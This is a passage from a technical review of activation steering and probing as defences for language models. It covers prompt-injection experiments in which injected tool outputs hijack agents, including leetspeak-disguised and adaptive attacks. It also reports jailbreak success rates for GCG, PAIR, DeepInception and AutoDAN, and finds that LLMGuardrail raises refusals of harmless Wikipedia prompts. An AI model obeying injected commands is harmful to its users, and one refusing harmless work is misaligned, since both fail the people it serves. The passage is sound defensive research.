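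Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contributed. Tracing finds where the information is during a normal run, which may not be where a change is most effective. Tracing was still useful because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works better than at other tokens. These experiments changed weights and used short factual prompts, so they don't show how well tracing predicts the best site for steering.

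### Reading whether text is an instruction or data

*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studies activation edits against indirect prompt injection. Whether a command is legitimate depends on its role as an instruction or as data, so a command that is legitimate from the user can be illegitimate in an email the agent is summarising.

The test of whether a probe can decode this role used 1,440 prompts. Half authorise a command ("Execute this request: Calculate 24 plus 76.") and half treat it as data ("Summarize this note: Calculate 24 plus 76."). Each version appears with and without quotation marks. A probe could score well just by detecting quotation marks if they usually accompanied data, so the strictest test reversed that association between training and evaluation. The probe still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier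 given only seven surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

Those seven features do not include the words themselves, so some of the probe's success may come from the difference between a request to execute something and a request to summarise it. No single phrasing was responsible, though, because the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.951 on Qwen when tested on a family of paraphrases left out of its training data.

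### Swapping one coordinate to change a tool choice

Yu and colleagues then computed a role direction $d$, the average activation for instructions minus the average for data, scaled to length 1. They tested it on 100 pairs of user requests, one calling for a weather tool ("Show me the weather in Reykjavik now.") and the other for a calculator ("Could you compute 24 plus 76?"). They ran the calculator request, and at its final token they replaced part of the activation $h$ with the corresponding part of the weather request's activation $h^D$:

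$$h' = h + \langle h^D - h,\ d \rangle\, d$$

This changes only the coordinate along the role direction. The reverse swap keeps that coordinate and replaces everything else, and a third swap replaces the whole activation. The table gives the share of tool choices that each swap flipped in Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Layer | Whole activation | Role coordinate only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
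| 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the role becomes readable at earlier layers than those where changing it has much effect. The table supports a narrower claim, because even replacing the whole activation at layers 8 to 16 flipped nothing. The failure there therefore isn't specific to role. The swap covers only the final token, so later layers can restore the original request from earlier positions, as they can after other early patches.

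The success at layers 18 to 22 is also odd. Both requests come from the user, so both are instructions, and a coordinate that recorded only the role should be almost the same in each. Swapping it should do nothing, but it produced about four fifths of the shift in the tools' logits that swapping the whole activation produced. The late-layer direction probably also carries information about what the model will do next, which would be natural because instructions and data usually call for different next steps. Yu and colleagues say that the test measures sensitivity along the direction and does not isolate a change of role.

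The layer where the effect jumps depends on the model, so a builder can't reuse a layer number from another model. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the whole activation began to have a large effect at layer 16 of 32. This late effect does not settle the earlier disagreement over early and late layers.

Yu and colleagues found a similar depth in real attacks. They used AgentDojo, a test environment where agents carry out tasks with tools and some tool outputs contain injected commands. For the same task, they paired a run in which the agent obeyed the injected command with one in which it resisted. When they copied the whole final-token activation at layer 20 from hijacked runs into resisted ones, 65.4% of the attacks succeeded. The reverse swap lowered the attack success rate in hijacked runs to 15.2%. When they used a random direction instead, 5.6% of the resisted runs ended in a successful attack.

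### An edit that needs no second run

A deployed guardrail has no matching safe run to copy from. Yu and colleagues therefore used a rule that needs only a direction $d$ of length 1 and the average projection of benign prompts onto it, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$:

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda \cdot \max(0,\ \langle h, d \rangle - \mu_{\text{clean}}) \cdot d$$

The rule subtracts $\lambda$ times the amount by which the activation exceeds the benign average along $d$. It does not change activations below the average.

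Suppose the benign average is 2 and an injected prompt has a projection of 5, an excess of 3. With $\lambda = 1$ the rule subtracts 3, which puts the projection exactly at the benign average. With $\lambda = 4$ it subtracts 12, and the projection falls to −7, well below the average. Benign prompts also vary, so many of them lie slightly above their own average and change too:

| Prompt | Before | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 32$ |
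|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 5 | 2 | −7 | −91 |
| Benign, slightly above average | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −13.5 |
| Benign, below average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Any multiple above 1 therefore removes the suspicious part of an activation and pushes it past the benign average, so the prompts that started highest end up lowest.

Yu and colleagues needed large multiples of the role direction. On 100 short injection prompts, applying it at layer 24 reduced attack success from 46% to 38% with $\lambda = 4$ and to 26% with $\lambda = 32$. Accuracy on benign tasks stayed at 100%. In a separate test, the injected text tried to insert a malicious argument, such as an attacker's email address, into a tool call. The edit cut the share of calls containing that argument from 88.2% to 12.4%.

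### The right direction and the right position

On AgentDojo, editing along the role direction at layer 20 with $\lambda = 32$ lowered attack success only from 34.6% to 33.8% over 240 runs in a simulated Slack workspace. Yu and colleagues lowered it to 21.2% by instead using as the direction the average activation in hijacked Slack runs minus the average in resisted ones, computed from runs outside the evaluation set. A direction built the same way for AgentDojo's Workspace tasks lowered attack success there from 31.2% to 18.8%. Success on benign tasks changed by less than two points.

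The patching experiments pointed to a useful depth but not a useful direction. The effective direction was an ordinary difference of averages between attack outcomes.

Position mattered as much as direction. Yu and colleagues edited different tokens in a smaller set of 96 runs, where attacks succeeded much more often before any edit:

| Edited position | Qwen: probe AUROC | Qwen: attack success | Llama: probe AUROC | Llama: attack success |
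|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | – | 83.3% |
| Last token before the action | 0.972 | 31.3% | 0.955 | 33.3% |
| The injected text | 0.842 | 28.1% | 0.835 | 30.2% |
| Last token of the tool output | – | – | 0.858 | 44.8% |
| A random token | 0.504 | 83.3% | 0.502 | 82.3% |

Probe accuracy separates the random token from the other positions but ranks those positions poorly as places to intervene. In Llama, the probe did slightly better on the last token of the tool output than on the injected text, yet editing the injected text prevented far more attacks.

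### Long runs, new channels and adaptive attacks

In the same 96 Qwen runs, editing at a later layer was less effective. With a single edited token, attack success was 31.3% at layer 20 but 54.2% at layer 24. Almost all the difference came from runs that had reached their third step or later, where attack success was 38.6% at layer 20 and 84.1% at layer 24. The two layers hardly differed in runs at their first step. Yet layer 24 had been the best place to edit on the short controlled prompts, so a builder who tuned the guardrail on those prompts would have chosen a layer that fails in long tasks.

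Two changes mostly removed the rebound. Editing the whole tool output at layer 24 reduced attack success to 32.3%, and editing at both layers 20 and 22 reduced it to 27.1%. In long runs, the injected command stays in the context while the agent works, so the model may be drawing on it again from positions the single edit did not change. Attention to the text surrounding the tool output increased between layers 20 and 24, but Yu and colleagues did not establish which components caused the rebound.

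The edits also transferred badly between channels, the sources through which a command can arrive. A direction learned from synthetic tool outputs cut the success of attacks in those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had little effect on Slack or on commands planted in the agent's long-term memory. A direction learned from the contrast between trusted and untrusted memory content cut the success of those planted commands from 62.4% to 18.5%. Reading role from the activations depended much less on the channel. After Yu and colleagues removed the part of the activations that identified the channel, the AUROC for role fell only from 0.972 to 0.958. A detector might therefore work across channels where an edit along one direction doesn't.

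The tool-output direction was less effective against disguised commands. It reduced the success rate of direct commands from 85.1% to 8.5%, but reduced that of commands in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, only from 62.1% to 48.5%. A direction estimated from disguised examples reduced the success rate of leetspeak commands to 22.4%.

The edit did not reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, these attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time without the edit and 27.4% with it. Yu and colleagues do not describe how the attacks adapted, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge or effort an attacker would need. Until someone repeats the test with a documented attack, the safest reading is that the edit reduces the success of ordinary injections but has not been shown to protect against an attacker who expects it.

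### Near-perfect readout without reliable correction

Basu, Patel and colleagues found a similar gap in medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026). They gave Qwen-2.5-7B 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard needing action. A probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the hazards (45%).

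To correct the 79 misses, they subtracted the average activation for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and added the resulting vector at layer 23. At a strength of 1, the vector corrected five misses but made the model miss five hazards it had previously detected. A random direction corrected seven misses and caused seven new ones. At a strength of 10, the vector corrected 19 misses and caused four new ones, leaving 60 of the original 79 uncorrected.

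They also tried a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which should be active at once. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but setting the strongest 20 to the levels seen in detected cases changed no outputs. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated. But rebuilding an activation from such features normally introduces small errors, so the complete lack of change could also mean that the edit never reached the model.

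The gap is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points claimed. That figure comes from subtracting the share of hazards detected (45%) from an AUROC (98.2%), which is a different measure. The answers were also scored by keywords, and refining that scoring raised the model's detection rate from 45% to 73%.

The probe may also have benefited from a confounder. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only recognised which source a text came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe's AUROC was already 0.954 at layer 3, which is consistent with it relying partly on such differences in style. A high AUROC is therefore weaker evidence that the model has recognised a danger than it first appears. The steering results remain poor regardless, since steering made few corrections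 under either scoring method.

### Patches that work through unused pathways

Patching avoids the weakness of probes because it changes the output. It can still mislead about where the model does its work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to check by hand. It turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as

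$$y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the signal travels through $h_3$. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

If we now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, the patched values are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the same output as for input 5, even though the patch didn't change $h_3$. The patch takes the difference between the runs from $h_1$ and adds part of it to $h_2$, a dormant pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

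Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small when the model had to name the person who receives an object. Replacing the entire activation inside the MLP at layer 8 did not help switch the model's answer to the other name. Yet patching a single direction there, found by optimising for that switch, closed 46.7% of the gap between the two names' logits. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Anything above 100% means the wrong name overtakes the right one. Makelov and colleagues think similar pathways could explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers that didn't seem to store them.

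Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check also rejects good explanations. In the toy network, $h_3$ is the pathway that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Patching its value from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1 gives an output of 5. If the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output is removed first, the same patch gives only 1.8, so the check would label $h_3$ an illusion too. Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a large shift in the logits matters even when the answer stays the same, since several components may contribute to the answer.

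The objection to the check is sound, at least for the toy network, but there is still a risk that an optimised patch works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Such an edit can still prevent harm, which may be all a guardrail needs. However, it would be poor evidence that the model normally handles danger at that site, and there would be less reason to expect it to work on unfamiliar prompts.

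### Edits that leave the normal range

Adding a plain difference of averages can also activate unused parts of a network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two categories. Category A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and category B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).

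The next layer contains a unit that adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and becomes active if the result is positive. The result is never above zero for the four original activations, but it is 0.5 for the edited activation, and this unit alone switches the decision to A. An experimenter would see the intervention succeed but learn nothing about how the network normally recognises category A.

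Such an edit can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a context signal below 1 normally cannot trigger a third, unrelated answer. After the edit, any signal above 0.75 triggers it. The intervention would look harmless in every test where the signal stayed below 0.75.

Some departures from the normal range are harmless because they occur in directions that don't affect later layers. Grant and colleagues found that three common intervention methods produced activations outside the usual distribution, but they don't claim that this invalidates the methods. They recommend measuring the departure and testing each intervention in varied contexts. In their synthetic experiments, larger departures were associated with worse performance under new conditions. The departures produced by Yu and colleagues' edit rule are worth measuring, because a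 multiple of 32 can push a projection far below any seen in benign prompts.

### Four controls for choosing a site

A builder can catch many of these problems by repeating the evaluation with one element of the edit changed. Yu and colleagues did this on their 240 Slack runs with Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Condition | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No edit | 34.6% |
| Random direction, layer 20 | 34.2% |
| Edit at layer 8 | 33.3% |
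| Slack direction, layer 20 | 21.2% |
| Slack direction, layer 20, tested on an unseen attack family | 24.6% |

The random-direction control tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect as the real edit, so it should change the activation by the same amount. Using the same $\lambda$ may not achieve this under Yu and colleagues' rule. The rule scales the edit by how far the activation's projection exceeds the benign average, and attacks probably exceed that average by less along a random direction, which would make the edit smaller. The control also has to run at the strength the guardrail will use. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at a strength of 10, the setting that gave their best result.

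Applying the edit at a layer other than the traced one tests whether the traced depth matters. Layer 8 is an easy comparison because patching had already had no effect there. Layers near the chosen one are more informative, as the difference between layers 20 and 24 in long runs shows.

The wrong-position control applies the edit at a random token elsewhere in the context and keeps the direction, layer and runs the same. In Yu and colleagues' test on Qwen, this edit prevented only one of 81 attacks, so the much larger effects at other positions are hard to attribute to general disruption. This control is most useful on complete tasks of realistic length, where the command has time to spread to other positions.

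Holding out an attack family tests whether the direction captures more than the wording of the attacks used to estimate it. Yu and colleagues estimated the direction from three families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this so that each family was held out once. About three quarters of the benefit on Slack remained. The 24.6% is an average over the four families, but the result for the worst family also matters because an attacker can choose that family.

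## Estimating a steering direction without the prompt's topic in it

Yu and colleagues' prompt-injection experiments showed that a guardrail can edit the right layer and token and still push the activations in the wrong direction. Chu and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the financial technology company Ant Group, published LLMGuardrail at the ACM's computer security conference in October 2024. It is based on the claim that subtracting activations within contrast pairs leaves part of the prompt's topic in the steering direction.

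### The causal graph

Chu and colleagues divide each prompt into a steering prompt $S$, which gives the instruction or attitude, and a semantic prompt $C$, which gives the topic. In "I love talking about weddings", "love" is the steering prompt and the rest is the semantic prompt. The model forms a direction representation, $R_+$ or $R_-$, from the steering prompt, and this representation should affect only the attitude of the output $Y$. The steering direction $\Delta R$ is the difference between $R_+$ and $R_-$.

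They then draw two causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. The first graph shows what they say earlier steering methods assume, which is that the topic $C$ influences both the steering prompt $S$ and the output $Y$ and is therefore a confounder. In ordinary text, for example, people probably write "love" about weddings more often than "hate". The confounder creates a backdoor path, $S \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$, meaning a path that starts with an arrow pointing into the supposed cause. Contrast pairs close this path because every topic appears once with each attitude, so the topic no longer predicts the attitude, much as in a trial where every patient takes both the drug and the placebo.

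The second graph splits the topic into two parts, one that shapes the content of the output ($R^{cy}$) and one that shapes its attitude ($R^{cd}$). Weddings are associated with happiness, so the topic leans positive before anyone adds an instruction. The graph therefore adds an arrow from $R^{cd}$ to $R_+$ and $R_-$. Pairing doesn't remove this influence, and Chu and colleagues conclude that the steering direction is biased.

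The paper's evidence comes from neutral prompts with no steering prompt. A probe classified the activations as positive or negative, and the proportions differed between language models. The paper attributes these differences to pre-training data. But the probe had to classify every neutral prompt as positive or negative, so an uneven split may also depend on its threshold.

### Which topic effects cancel in the subtraction

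Even if the lean is real, it may not reach the steering direction. One can write any activation as a sum of four parts:

$$a(S, C) = m + s(S) + t(C) + i(S, C)$$

Here $m$ is common to all prompts, $s$ is the effect of the instruction and $t$ is the effect of the topic. The last term, $i$, is the interaction, meaning whatever a particular combination of instruction and topic adds beyond the two separate effects. Subtracting within a pair gives

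$$a(+, C) - a(-, C) = [s(+) - s(-)] + [i(+, C) - i(-, C)]$$

The subtraction removes the topic effect $t(C)$, whatever its size, so only the interaction can distort the direction. The positive lean that the probe experiment measures in neutral wedding prompts is a topic effect, so it cancels.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for attitude and the second for wedding imagery:

| Assumption | "Love" prompt | "Hate" prompt | Difference |
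|---|---|---|---|
| The topic has no lean | (3, 4) | (−3, 4) | (6, 0) |
| The topic adds 2 to attitude | (5, 4) | (−1, 4) | (6, 0) |
| The topic also weakens "hate" | (5, 4) | (1, 4) | (4, 0) |
| "Love" also strengthens wedding imagery | (5, 6) | (−1, 4) | (6, 2) |

The lean in the second row cancels completely. The interaction in the third row shortens the direction without turning it, so a developer can correct for it by adjusting the steering strength. Only the last row is a real problem, because steering along (6, 2) would put wedding imagery into answers on any topic.

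Averaging over varied topics reduces the problem. If one pair in ten is about weddings and the others give (6, 0), the average is (6, 0.2), compared with (6, 2) when all the pairs are about weddings.

Statisticians would call this effect modification, not confounding. The topic changes how much the instruction does, but after pairing, the topic no longer affects which instruction a prompt contains. A plain average difference is correct for the topics in its pairs but may be wrong for others. Similarly, a drug trial that enrols only young patients can correctly measure the average effect in that group and still be a poor guide to the effect in older patients. A developer could address this by removing the interaction between topic and instruction, as LLMGuardrail tries to do, or by collecting pairs on more topics.

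One can also measure the interaction directly by taking the "love" minus "hate" difference for weddings and subtracting the same difference for another topic, such as taxes. If there is no interaction, the result is zero apart from noise. Each comparison needs only four prompts and no training. Chu and colleagues do not report such a test, so they haven't shown how large the distortion is. In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, they conceded that "residual biases or subtle interactions" might remain after their training. The conference version omits this discussion of limitations.

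### Training a block against an adversary

LLMGuardrail estimates its direction in five steps.

1. Choose the layers. Chu and colleagues train a linear probe at every layer to predict the target attribute, such as toxicity, and keep the layers with the highest accuracy on held-out data. The middle layers tend to do best.
2. Replace the activations at those layers. A small trainable block computes $\hat{r}^{l} = BA\,r^{l-1}$, where $r^{l-1}$ is the activation from the layer before. The matrix $A$ compresses it from $d$ numbers to a much smaller number $m$, and $B$ expands it again. The design comes from LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning that adds such a product to what a layer already computes. Here the product replaces the layer's output.
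3. Train an adversary. A small network reads the new activations at the tokens of the semantic prompt and tries to predict whether the output will have the desired attribute. The block learns to make this prediction fail.
4. Preserve the output. A reconstruction loss penalises the block when the model's predictions differ from those of the original model.
5. Run prompts with positive and negative steering prefixes through the trained block, subtract the activations token by token, and average over tokens and samples.

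Steps 3 and 4 happen together, through a gradient reversal layer placed between the block and the adversary. It changes nothing on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. If raising some number in the activation would help the adversary, the adversary's own weights learn to use that number while the block learns to lower it. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{pre} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{debias}$$

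where $\mathcal{L}_{pre}$ is the reconstruction loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the debiasing loss, the part that involves the adversary.

This design could remove the effect of the steering instruction along with the topic's influence on the output. The steering prefix comes before the semantic prompt, and attention carries information forward, so the tokens that the adversary reads contain both effects. The adversary's labels do not separate them, because they record only whether the output has the desired attribute, which both effects help to predict. If the labels always matched the prefix and the block defeated every possible adversary, the positive and negative activations at these tokens would have the same average, and the steering direction there would be zero.

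The reconstruction loss works against this, because the model needs information about the instruction to reproduce its original answers. Training therefore ends in a compromise between keeping the instruction and hiding the lean. Chu and colleagues found that the reconstruction loss mattered more to performance than the debiasing loss. The average in step 5 also covers the whole input, including the prefix, which the adversary never receives, so features specific to the prefixes' wording can enter the direction unchanged.

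The block restricts which steering directions are possible. Activations in Llama 2 7B have 4,096 dimensions, but if $m$ were 8, every activation leaving the block, and therefore the steering direction, would be a combination of eight fixed vectors. The printed formula also has no attention term, so a replaced layer would bring in nothing from other positions. The printed debiasing loss is odd because it sums signed errors, which can cancel. The software may well use a standard classification loss and keep more of the original layer than the formula does.

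### Scoring tokens with the same direction

Chu and colleagues also use the finished direction to explain outputs. For each generated token, they average its activations over the chosen layers, do the same with the steering direction, and take the dot product. A high score means the token lies along the desired direction. They shade the text by score and can list the lowest-scoring tokens as signs of the undesired attribute. The average score over the whole answer measures its overall alignment.

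This score is a readout, like the score from a probe, so it doesn't show that the highlighted tokens caused the rest of the answer. It also isn't an independent check on the steering direction, because it uses that direction. If the direction contains wedding imagery, mentions of weddings will get high scores.

### An edit that amplifies either sign

During use, LLMGuardrail changes the activation $r$ of each generated token according to

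$$\hat{r} = r + \beta\,\frac{r^{\mathsf{T}} \Delta\hat{r}}{\lVert \Delta\hat{r} \rVert^2}\,\Delta\hat{r}$$

where $\Delta\hat{r}$ is the steering direction and $\beta$ the strength. The fraction measures how far the activation already extends along the direction. Chu and colleagues found that a strength of about 2 worked best.

Suppose $\beta = 2$ and the direction is (1, 0), where a positive component along the direction means safer output. For the activation (2, 1), the dot product is 2, so the edit adds 2 × 2 × (1, 0) = (4, 0) and produces (6, 1). For (−2, 1), the dot product is −2, so the edit adds (−4, 0) and produces (−6, 1). The formula triples the component along the direction whatever its sign, so it moves an activation that starts on the unsafe side further in the unsafe direction.

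| Operation | Starting from (2, 1) | Starting from (−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Add the direction twice | (4, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Remove the component along the direction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| LLMGuardrail's formula, $\beta = 2$ | (6, 1) | (−6, 1) |

The paper's description doesn't resolve this. Chu and colleagues write that the operation amplifies the component that matches the steering direction, but also that it works by "projecting out" that component, which normally means removing it. A $\beta$ of −1 would remove it, but they report positive values. The May 2024 version has the same formula with the same plus sign, so the sign is not a misprint introduced for the conference. The paper doesn't link to any code, and the formula alone isn't enough to determine what their software does.

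The formula could still work as printed if nearly all activations already had a positive component along the steering direction, which is possible because activations often share a large common offset. Suppose this component is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 3 for a safe one. With $\beta = 2$, they move to 3 and 9. Both move in the desired direction, but the unsafe prompt moves by only 2 and the safe one by 6, even though the unsafe prompt needed the correction more. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign of this component on harmful prompts before using the formula.

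Chu and colleagues also tested simply adding the same direction, which doesn't have this problem. On Llama 2 7B, this reduced the share of toxic answers on one benchmark from 43.57% to 19.10%, while the formula above reduced it to 13.01%. Most of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on the formula.

### Results on Llama 2 7B

The main tests used Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, two families of open models from 2023. Chu and colleagues measured toxicity with ToxiGen, a machine-written collection of toxic and benign sentences about 13 minority groups, and with the harmful requests in AdvBench. They used a classifier called HateBERT to identify toxic answers. A third benchmark, BOLD, consists of prompts from Wikipedia about subjects such as professions and religions.

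The experiments compared LLMGuardrail with four other steering methods and two ways of training the model on preferences supplied by GPT-4. Among the steering methods, LAT-Reading uses one fixed reading vector, LAT-Contrast computes a new vector for each input, LoRRA trains the change into small adapters, and mean-centring subtracts a general average activation from the average for desirable text. The two training methods were direct preference optimisation (DPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

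| Llama 2 7B | ToxiGen: toxic | AdvBench: toxic | BOLD: refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 43.57% | 34.42% | 0.45% |
| Mean-centring | 30.29% | 28.46% | 3.80% |
| LAT-Reading | 30.43% | 19.04% | 3.67% |
| LoRRA | 25.43% | 22.27% | 3.57% |
| LAT-Contrast | 23.57% | 21.50% | 3.91% |
| DPO | 18.02% | 20.92% | 6.34% |
| PPO | 13.52% | 18.36% | 7.85% |
| LLMGuardrail | 13.01% | 19.15% | 8.00% |
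| LLMGuardrail without debiasing loss | 25.35% | 21.34% | 5.77% |
| LLMGuardrail without layer selection | 15.52% | 21.47% | 7.68% |
| LLMGuardrail without reconstruction loss | 49.00% | 35.57% | 0.33% |

On ToxiGen, LLMGuardrail clearly beat the other steering methods and matched PPO, which needs a preference dataset and a separate reward model. On AdvBench, it tied with LAT-Reading, the simplest of the methods built on reading vectors, with a difference of 0.11 points, or less than one prompt in 500. PPO did slightly better than both. LLMGuardrail therefore didn't outperform the baselines on this model and benchmark, although Chu and colleagues write that it does so consistently. The tables give no measure of spread, so small differences in either direction mean little.

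Without any defence, Llama 2 7B refused only 65.58% of the AdvBench requests, whereas the safety-trained models that Zhao and colleagues tested gave no harmful answers to such requests. The results are therefore stronger evidence about repairing a model that often fails to refuse than about improving one that already refuses plain harmful requests.

Removing the debiasing loss comes closest to testing the causal argument. Without it, toxic output on ToxiGen still fell by 18 points, about 60% of the full improvement. The debiasing loss accounted for the other 12 points, which is a large effect for one term in a loss function, but on AdvBench it accounted for only about 2 points. Even without this loss, the steering direction isn't a plain average difference, because the activations still pass through the trained block. Chu and colleagues didn't run LLMGuardrail with the original activations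 and everything else unchanged, which would have shown what the block contributes.

The condition labelled "without layer selection" still used a fixed set of middle layers, six of the 32 in Llama 2 7B, so the comparison tested less than the label suggests. Choosing layers by probe accuracy improved on this default by 2.5 points on ToxiGen and 2.3 on AdvBench. It is unknown whether layers chosen by causal tracing would do better.

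Without the reconstruction loss, the result was worse than no defence. This may be because a block trained only to defeat the adversary can do so by destroying information, including information about the instruction, leaving little of it for the subtraction to recover.

On TruthfulQA, LLMGuardrail raised the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 31.11% to 40.45%, just ahead of PPO at 40.05%. Its answers were truthful less often than PPO's (42.31% against 51.62%) but informative more often (95.60% against 77.59%). Chu and colleagues define the combined score as the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, but for Llama 2 7B every combined score equals the product of the two separate rates. The product matches that share only if truthful answers are as likely to be informative as false ones. Evasive answers are often truthful but uninformative, so the real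 share is probably lower, especially for PPO.

LLMGuardrail worked about equally well at all three sizes of Vicuna, reducing toxic output on ToxiGen by 30.7 points at 7 billion parameters, 29.9 at 13 billion and 28.9 at 33 billion. Chu and colleagues also report that the benefits grow with model size, but the larger models ended with slightly lower toxicity because they started slightly lower.

### More refusals, including harmless prompts

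Nearly all of the drop in toxicity came from refusals. On AdvBench, the refusal rate with LLMGuardrail was 80.85% and the toxic rate was 19.15%, which together account for every response. On ToxiGen, the two rates add up to 99.3%, so in practice both benchmarks measure how often the model refuses.

Chu and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, but their BOLD results give some indication of it. The prompts come from Wikipedia, and most such text is harmless to continue. Llama 2 7B refused 0.45% of the prompts without a defence and 8.00% with LLMGuardrail. The test used 120 prompts from each of five subject areas, so refusals rose from about 3 to 48. Vicuna 7B's refusal rate rose from 35.00% to 59.55%. Chu and colleagues count these increases as improvements, on the grounds that a refusal avoids biased language, but a refusal also fails a user who wants a sentence about a profession completed.

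The ToxiGen results may have the same problem. The dataset contains both benign and toxic sentences, and in the first version of the paper Chu and colleagues describe their 700 examples as a representative sample. If a sizeable share of these were benign, the model should have answered some of the 86.29% of prompts it refused.

This also complicates the evidence for the debiasing loss. Adding the loss reduced toxic output on ToxiGen from 25.35% to 13.01% but raised refusals on BOLD from 5.77% to 8.00%. PPO and DPO show a similar pattern, with less toxicity and more BOLD refusals than the other steering methods. A cleaner direction would ideally reduce toxic output without causing more refusals on harmless prompts, while a direction that pushed harder towards refusal would increase refusals everywhere. To separate these explanations, one could adjust the steering strength until the versions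 with and without the loss refused the same share of BOLD prompts, then compare their toxicity.

The benchmarks also leave out ordinary work such as coding or summarising. The informativeness score on TruthfulQA rose from 89.52% to 95.60%, which suggests that steering towards truthfulness did not make the model evasive. But Chu and colleagues used different steering prompts for each benchmark, so that result is not evidence about the direction they used against toxicity.

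### A direction learned from one group

If a steering direction contains the topic of the prompts it was estimated from, it should work less well on other topics. Chu and colleagues estimated a direction from ToxiGen examples about women and applied it to sentences about five other groups. The table gives the share of toxic outputs from Llama 2 7B.

| Target group | No defence | LoRRA | PPO | LLMGuardrail |
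|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35.20% | 15.00% | 10.36% | 8.13% |
| Muslim | 26.11% | 25.33% | 24.80% | 23.15% |
| Native American | 21.76% | 8.33% | 2.60% | 0% |
| Latino | 69.66% | 53.67% | 43.55% | 42.62% |
| Jewish | 19.17% | 9.26% | 4.30% | 0% |

The direction clearly transferred, and LLMGuardrail did best for every group. The result for Latino targets is still poor, with more than four in ten outputs toxic. The small improvement for Muslim targets may come from a misprint. The refusal rate without a defence was 53.48%, which suggests a toxic rate of around 46%, because the two rates add up to nearly 100% in the other rows.

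It is less clear whether debiasing explains the transfer. If it helped mainly by removing topic content, LLMGuardrail's lead should be larger on unfamiliar groups than in the main test. Its lead over LoRRA shrank from 12.4 points to an average of 7.5, while its lead over PPO grew from 0.5 points to 2.3. The groups also differ in difficulty, and a toxic rate of zero leaves no room for a larger lead. The results don't include LLMGuardrail without its debiasing loss. If that version did nearly as well on women but much worse on the other groups, it would directly support the argument about topics.

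### Jailbreaks on Vicuna

The first version of the paper had no jailbreak test. Chu and colleagues added one for the conference version, testing Vicuna 7B on a subset of AdvBench with four attacks. GCG appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, AutoDAN evolves readable prompts, PAIR uses another language model to rewrite the request, and DeepInception places it inside nested fictional stories.

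| Attack | Success without LLMGuardrail | Success with LLMGuardrail |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 16.20% | 2.91% |
| PAIR | 30.15% | 20.26% |
| DeepInception | 56.34% | 35.15% |
| AutoDAN | 74.06% | 56.28% |

Chu and colleagues report an average reduction of 44.11%, which is the mean of the four relative reductions. The 82% reduction for GCG, the weakest attack, raises this mean considerably. The average reduction is about 15.5 percentage points, and AutoDAN still succeeded more than half the time. They do not say whether any attack was optimised against the steered model, so the figures don't establish how well LLMGuardrail would defend against an attacker who knows about it.

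To explain the effect, they plotted activations at layer 7 with t-SNE, a method that shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Jailbreak prompts lay near the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts, and LLMGuardrail moved them into the unsafe region, where the model would be expected to refuse. This fits poorly with the printed edit formula, which moves an activation in proportion to its existing component along the direction. If the boundary were at zero, a prompt near it would hardly move, for example from 0.1 to 0.3. Either the boundary is well away from zero or the software doesn't follow the printed formula. t-SNE also distorts distances, so the plot can't show how large the shift was.

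### Different directions with the same effect

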